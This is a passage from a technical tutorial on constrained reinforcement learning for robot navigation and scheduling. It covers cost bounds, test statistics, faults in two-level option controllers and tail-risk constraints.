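A policy with a lower average cost can also have more of the accidents that the cost is meant to prevent. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted each step too close to an obstacle as a cost of 1. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, collided in 4.0% of runs, while their own method had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. This difference in collisions is small compared with the variation in the results. One possible reason for it is that a collision ends the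 run, so a robot that crashes early stops accumulating cost.

None of these measures covers harm during training. A policy that passes every test may have caused thousands of near misses while learning. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real lobby, where the designer should also report the total constraint cost accumulated during training.

### From an average to a bound on bad episodes

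An expected-cost limit does restrict how often very bad episodes can occur. If a share $p$ of episodes cost at least $a$ and no episode has a negative cost, the average is at least $pa$. Rearranging gives Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C \ge a) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a} \;\le\; \frac{d}{a}.$$

With a limit of 25, at most 25% of episodes can have a total cost of 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a total cost of 1,000 or more. A designer who wants at least 99% of episodes to have a total cost below 100 can set the limit to 1. At the bus depot, a policy that meets the limit of 0.025 can have a total shortfall of 5 or more on at most 0.5% of days. The inequality does not bound the share of days with any shortfall, because a shortfall can be arbitrarily small.

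Without more information, no bound better than Markov's inequality is possible. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 95% of runs and a cost of $L$ in the rest, which meets the limit as long as its average cost, $0.05L$, does not exceed it. With a limit of 25, $L$ can be as high as 500, which is exactly the worst case that Markov's inequality allows.

Knowing the standard deviation $\sigma$ as well as the mean $m$ often gives a much tighter bound. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any $a$ above the mean:

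$$\Pr(C \ge a) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (a-m)^2}.$$

If the mean and standard deviation are both 10, the chance of a cost of 100 or more is at most 1.2%, whereas Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 10%. Assuming a bell curve would give a far smaller figure, but it could be too low. On two of their tasks, Tangri and Calliess found that a bell curve with the measured mean and standard deviation understated the chance of exceeding the limit by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

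Both inequalities use the true mean, which a short test can badly underestimate. If 1% of episodes have a cost of 3,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the true mean is 30. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no costly episode, in which case the sample mean is zero.

### What zero violations in 500 episodes shows

If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

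$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 500$, this is about 0.6%, or one episode in 167. A fleet that makes 200 deliveries a day could therefore have more than one violation a day even after a test with none. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a violation. The same method gives an upper bound when the test has some violations. For example, 12 in 500 is a measured rate of 2.4%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9%.

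A test with no violations is even weaker evidence about expected cost, because it doesn't show how costly a violation would be. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, a violation rate of 0.6% allows an expected cost of up to 6. That is within a limit of 25 but 20 times a limit of 0.3.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Qi and colleagues tested each bus policy on 500 days drawn from only about 120 calendar days, so each day's prices and sunshine must appear about four times on average. The repeats are not identical, because travel times vary at random. But if violations depended mainly on the weather and prices, the test would be equivalent to closer to 120 independent episodes than 500, and observing no violations would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 2.5%.

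### Why training runs need their own test

Five hundred episodes test one trained policy. Retraining for a new building with the same algorithm but different random numbers produces a different policy, which may not be safe. To estimate how often training produces a safe policy, the designer has to count training runs instead of episodes. If three out of three runs pass, up to 63% of future runs could still fail, at 95% confidence. If 30 out of 30 pass, that limit falls to about 10%.

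An average over training runs can hide the ones that fail. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times and required that at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit. On a small grid with icy tiles, their method averaged 1.6%, but four of its runs were above 2%. A rival method averaged almost exactly 2%, and nearly half of its runs were above 2%. These figures come from the second half of training, so they show how often training settles on a safe policy but not how safe the early policies were.

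The designer needs to test every run on the same episodes, and then test the run chosen for service again on new ones. Suppose ten policies all have a true violation rate of 1% and each is tested on 200 episodes. There is a 76% chance that at least one of them shows no violations by luck, and the designer could choose it even though it is no safer than the others.

### A table of faults

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
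|---|---|---|
| Measured cost is well above the high level's estimate, especially for long options | The code misses cost inside options | Set the cost to 1 on every step and turn off discounting. A 60-step option should record 60 |
| The estimated cost of a route changes when the same route consists of more, shorter options | The code discounts once per option | Place a single cost of 1 right after a 60-step option. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it should count as 0.55 |
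| Cost comes late in long runs of one option | The option is too long to interrupt | Repeat the episodes with a new high-level choice every few steps |
| $\lambda$ keeps growing while cost stays above $d$ | No policy can meet the limit, or the cost critic does not distinguish safe choices from unsafe ones | Train for minimum cost alone, ignoring reward |
| Cost rises although the high level has not changed | An option policy changed after the high level was trained | Measure each option's cost, length and end states again, or restore the old options |
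| Every option passes alone but whole episodes fail | Safe options are unsafe in sequence | Start each option from the states where the others end |
| Cost rises when training ends | The finished controller always takes the most likely option instead of sampling | Run the same policy both ways |

The last fault can affect a policy that was correct in training. On the two-leg journey, the best policy goes fast on the first leg half the time. If training ends with a 0.51 probability of going fast and the finished controller always takes the more likely choice, it goes fast every time, and the expected cost rises from about 0.3 to 0.5.

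A sequence of options can be unsafe because one option may leave the robot in a state that the next cannot handle, as at the lift doors. Small risks can also add up. If an episode runs 20 options and each has an independent 1% chance of a violation, about 18% of episodes contain at least one violation.

If the multiplier keeps growing, the designer can train the policies to minimize cost alone, first with both levels learning and then with one level frozen. Suppose the limit is 0.3. If the lowest cost is 0.1 with both levels learning but 0.5 with the option policies frozen, the problem is in the option policies. If it is 0.5 even with both levels learning, the limit is probably too tight for the task or for the available options. If the lowest cost is below 0.3 in every case, the designer can check the cost critic next.

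He et al. put an upper bound on the multiplier $\lambda$, and *BCPPO* also clips it, but the bus scheduler does not. A bound keeps $\lambda$ from taking a long time to come back down, which matters at the depot because $\lambda$ rises much faster than it falls there. The bound does not make the controller safe, however, and if $\lambda$ stays at its maximum, the controller is probably still over the limit.

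### When a running option becomes unsafe

The high-level policy chooses an option using the information available when the option starts. The lobby may be empty when the robot sets off and full ten steps later. The option's average cost can be low even if that crossing has a high cost, because the average includes all the crossings where the lobby stayed empty.

There are three main remedies. Early termination ends the option when danger appears, so the high level can choose again. Per-step monitoring keeps the option running but replaces unsafe actions. Shorter options let the high level choose more often. No published work seems to have tested all three on the same two-level controller, but a simple model shows how they differ.

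Suppose a crossing takes 20 steps, and in 10% of crossings a group of people walks into the robot's path, with equal probability at each step. Each step near the group costs 1 until the robot reacts or the crossing ends, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1. Making a new high-level decision takes one step, a detour takes 20, and steering round the group takes five.

| Remedy | Expected cost per crossing | Reward lost per crossing |
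|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0 |
| Options of five steps | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Early termination | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Per-step monitoring | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Shorter options lose reward on every crossing, even when nobody gets in the robot's way, because the robot pauses three more times. If high-level decisions took no time, this loss would fall to 0.15. Early termination loses reward only when something triggers it, including false alarms. If the robot also stopped needlessly in 5% of crossings, the loss from early termination would rise from 0.20 to about 0.30.

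Monitoring does best here because the robot can steer round the group. However, a monitor that only replaces single actions cannot choose another route. If the group blocked the way for 100 steps, the robot would lose an average of 0.95 reward per crossing. A sensible combination is to let the monitor act immediately and to end the option if the monitor intervenes for several steps in a row.

Tomashevskiy bounds the reward lost to monitoring. If the monitor intervenes with probability at most $\eta$ at each step, and each intervention changes that step's reward by at most $\Delta_r$, the value changes by at most $\eta\Delta_r/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\Delta_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.1. It leaves out later effects of an intervention, such as missing the lift, so it suits brief corrections better than cases where a robot is stuck behind a crowd.

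The robot should stop an option while it still has a safe way out, rather than after a near miss. That means stopping when the least expected cost of finishing safely is about to exceed its remaining budget. Jamgochian and colleagues' planner already updates the budget at every step, but to apply this rule it would also need an estimate of that least cost. The robot also needs an option that can start from wherever it stops, such as the emergency braking option for cars.

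After adding any of these remedies, the designer has to measure the option model again, as with a safety filter. The designer then has to retrain the high level, or the remedy will itself cause one of the faults in the table.

### Training against the tail

Several methods from 2026 limit high-cost episodes directly instead of limiting average cost. *SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that high totals can count for more. *BCPPO* keeps the limit on average cost but also adjusts the policy update using disagreement among several cost critics.

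Tangri and Calliess limit the probability $\varepsilon$ of exceeding the cost limit. Counting the violations in each batch of training data gives a poor signal when violations are rare, since 100 episodes contain only about two at a rate of 2%. Their method uses the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the episodes instead. By Cantelli's inequality, the requirement holds if

$$m + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1} \;\le\; d.$$

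For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This very cautious requirement reduces reward. On three tasks, between 0.2% and 1.6% of episodes exceeded the limit, the lowest rates of any method tested. But the method's reward was 81 on a walking task and 0.67 on the icy grid, compared with 203 and 0.96 for a less safe method.

He and colleagues limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. After training, they also calculate every action the policy could take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. In 99.1% of the states they checked, all of those actions stayed within the safety margins. A similar check on a two-level controller would have to include the choice of option, because a small sensor error could make the robot choose a different option and therefore take a very different action.

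Tail limits don't always work. On the navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including two based on CVaR. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was still above about 130, against a limit of 25. On simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the limit without the return collapsing. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower cost limit.

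Their explanation is that the tail can be controlled if the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. A designer can check the test records for such episodes before changing the training method. If they are common, the options used in them are a good place to start. If they are rare, a stricter limit will probably just make the robot stop doing its task.

Tangri and Calliess, He and colleagues, and Tetteh and Fleming all trained flat policies. The closest two-level method is older. In *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues trained options to minimise average loss while keeping the average loss in the worst 10% of episodes under a limit. A limit on the worst episodes does not split into separate limits for each option, so they added the accumulated loss to the state. The high-level policy, the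 option policies and the termination conditions can all depend on this total, so an option can learn to stop when an episode is going badly.

The method was tested on three simulated robots with uncertain properties, such as body mass and ground friction, and each version was trained 36 times. On average, the method met its tail limit in every setting and did better in ordinary conditions than two methods that trained only for the worst case. With a running robot, one option learned to steady the body and was active mainly under rare conditions.

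Hiraoka and colleagues define loss as negative reward, so their limit prevents very poor performance rather than harm. For a CMDP, a designer could keep the reward as the objective, apply the tail limit to a separate safety cost, and include the accumulated safety cost in the state at both levels. The value identities would still hold for this larger state, but the critics would have to learn from the few episodes in the tail, and a rarely used option would appear in even fewer.
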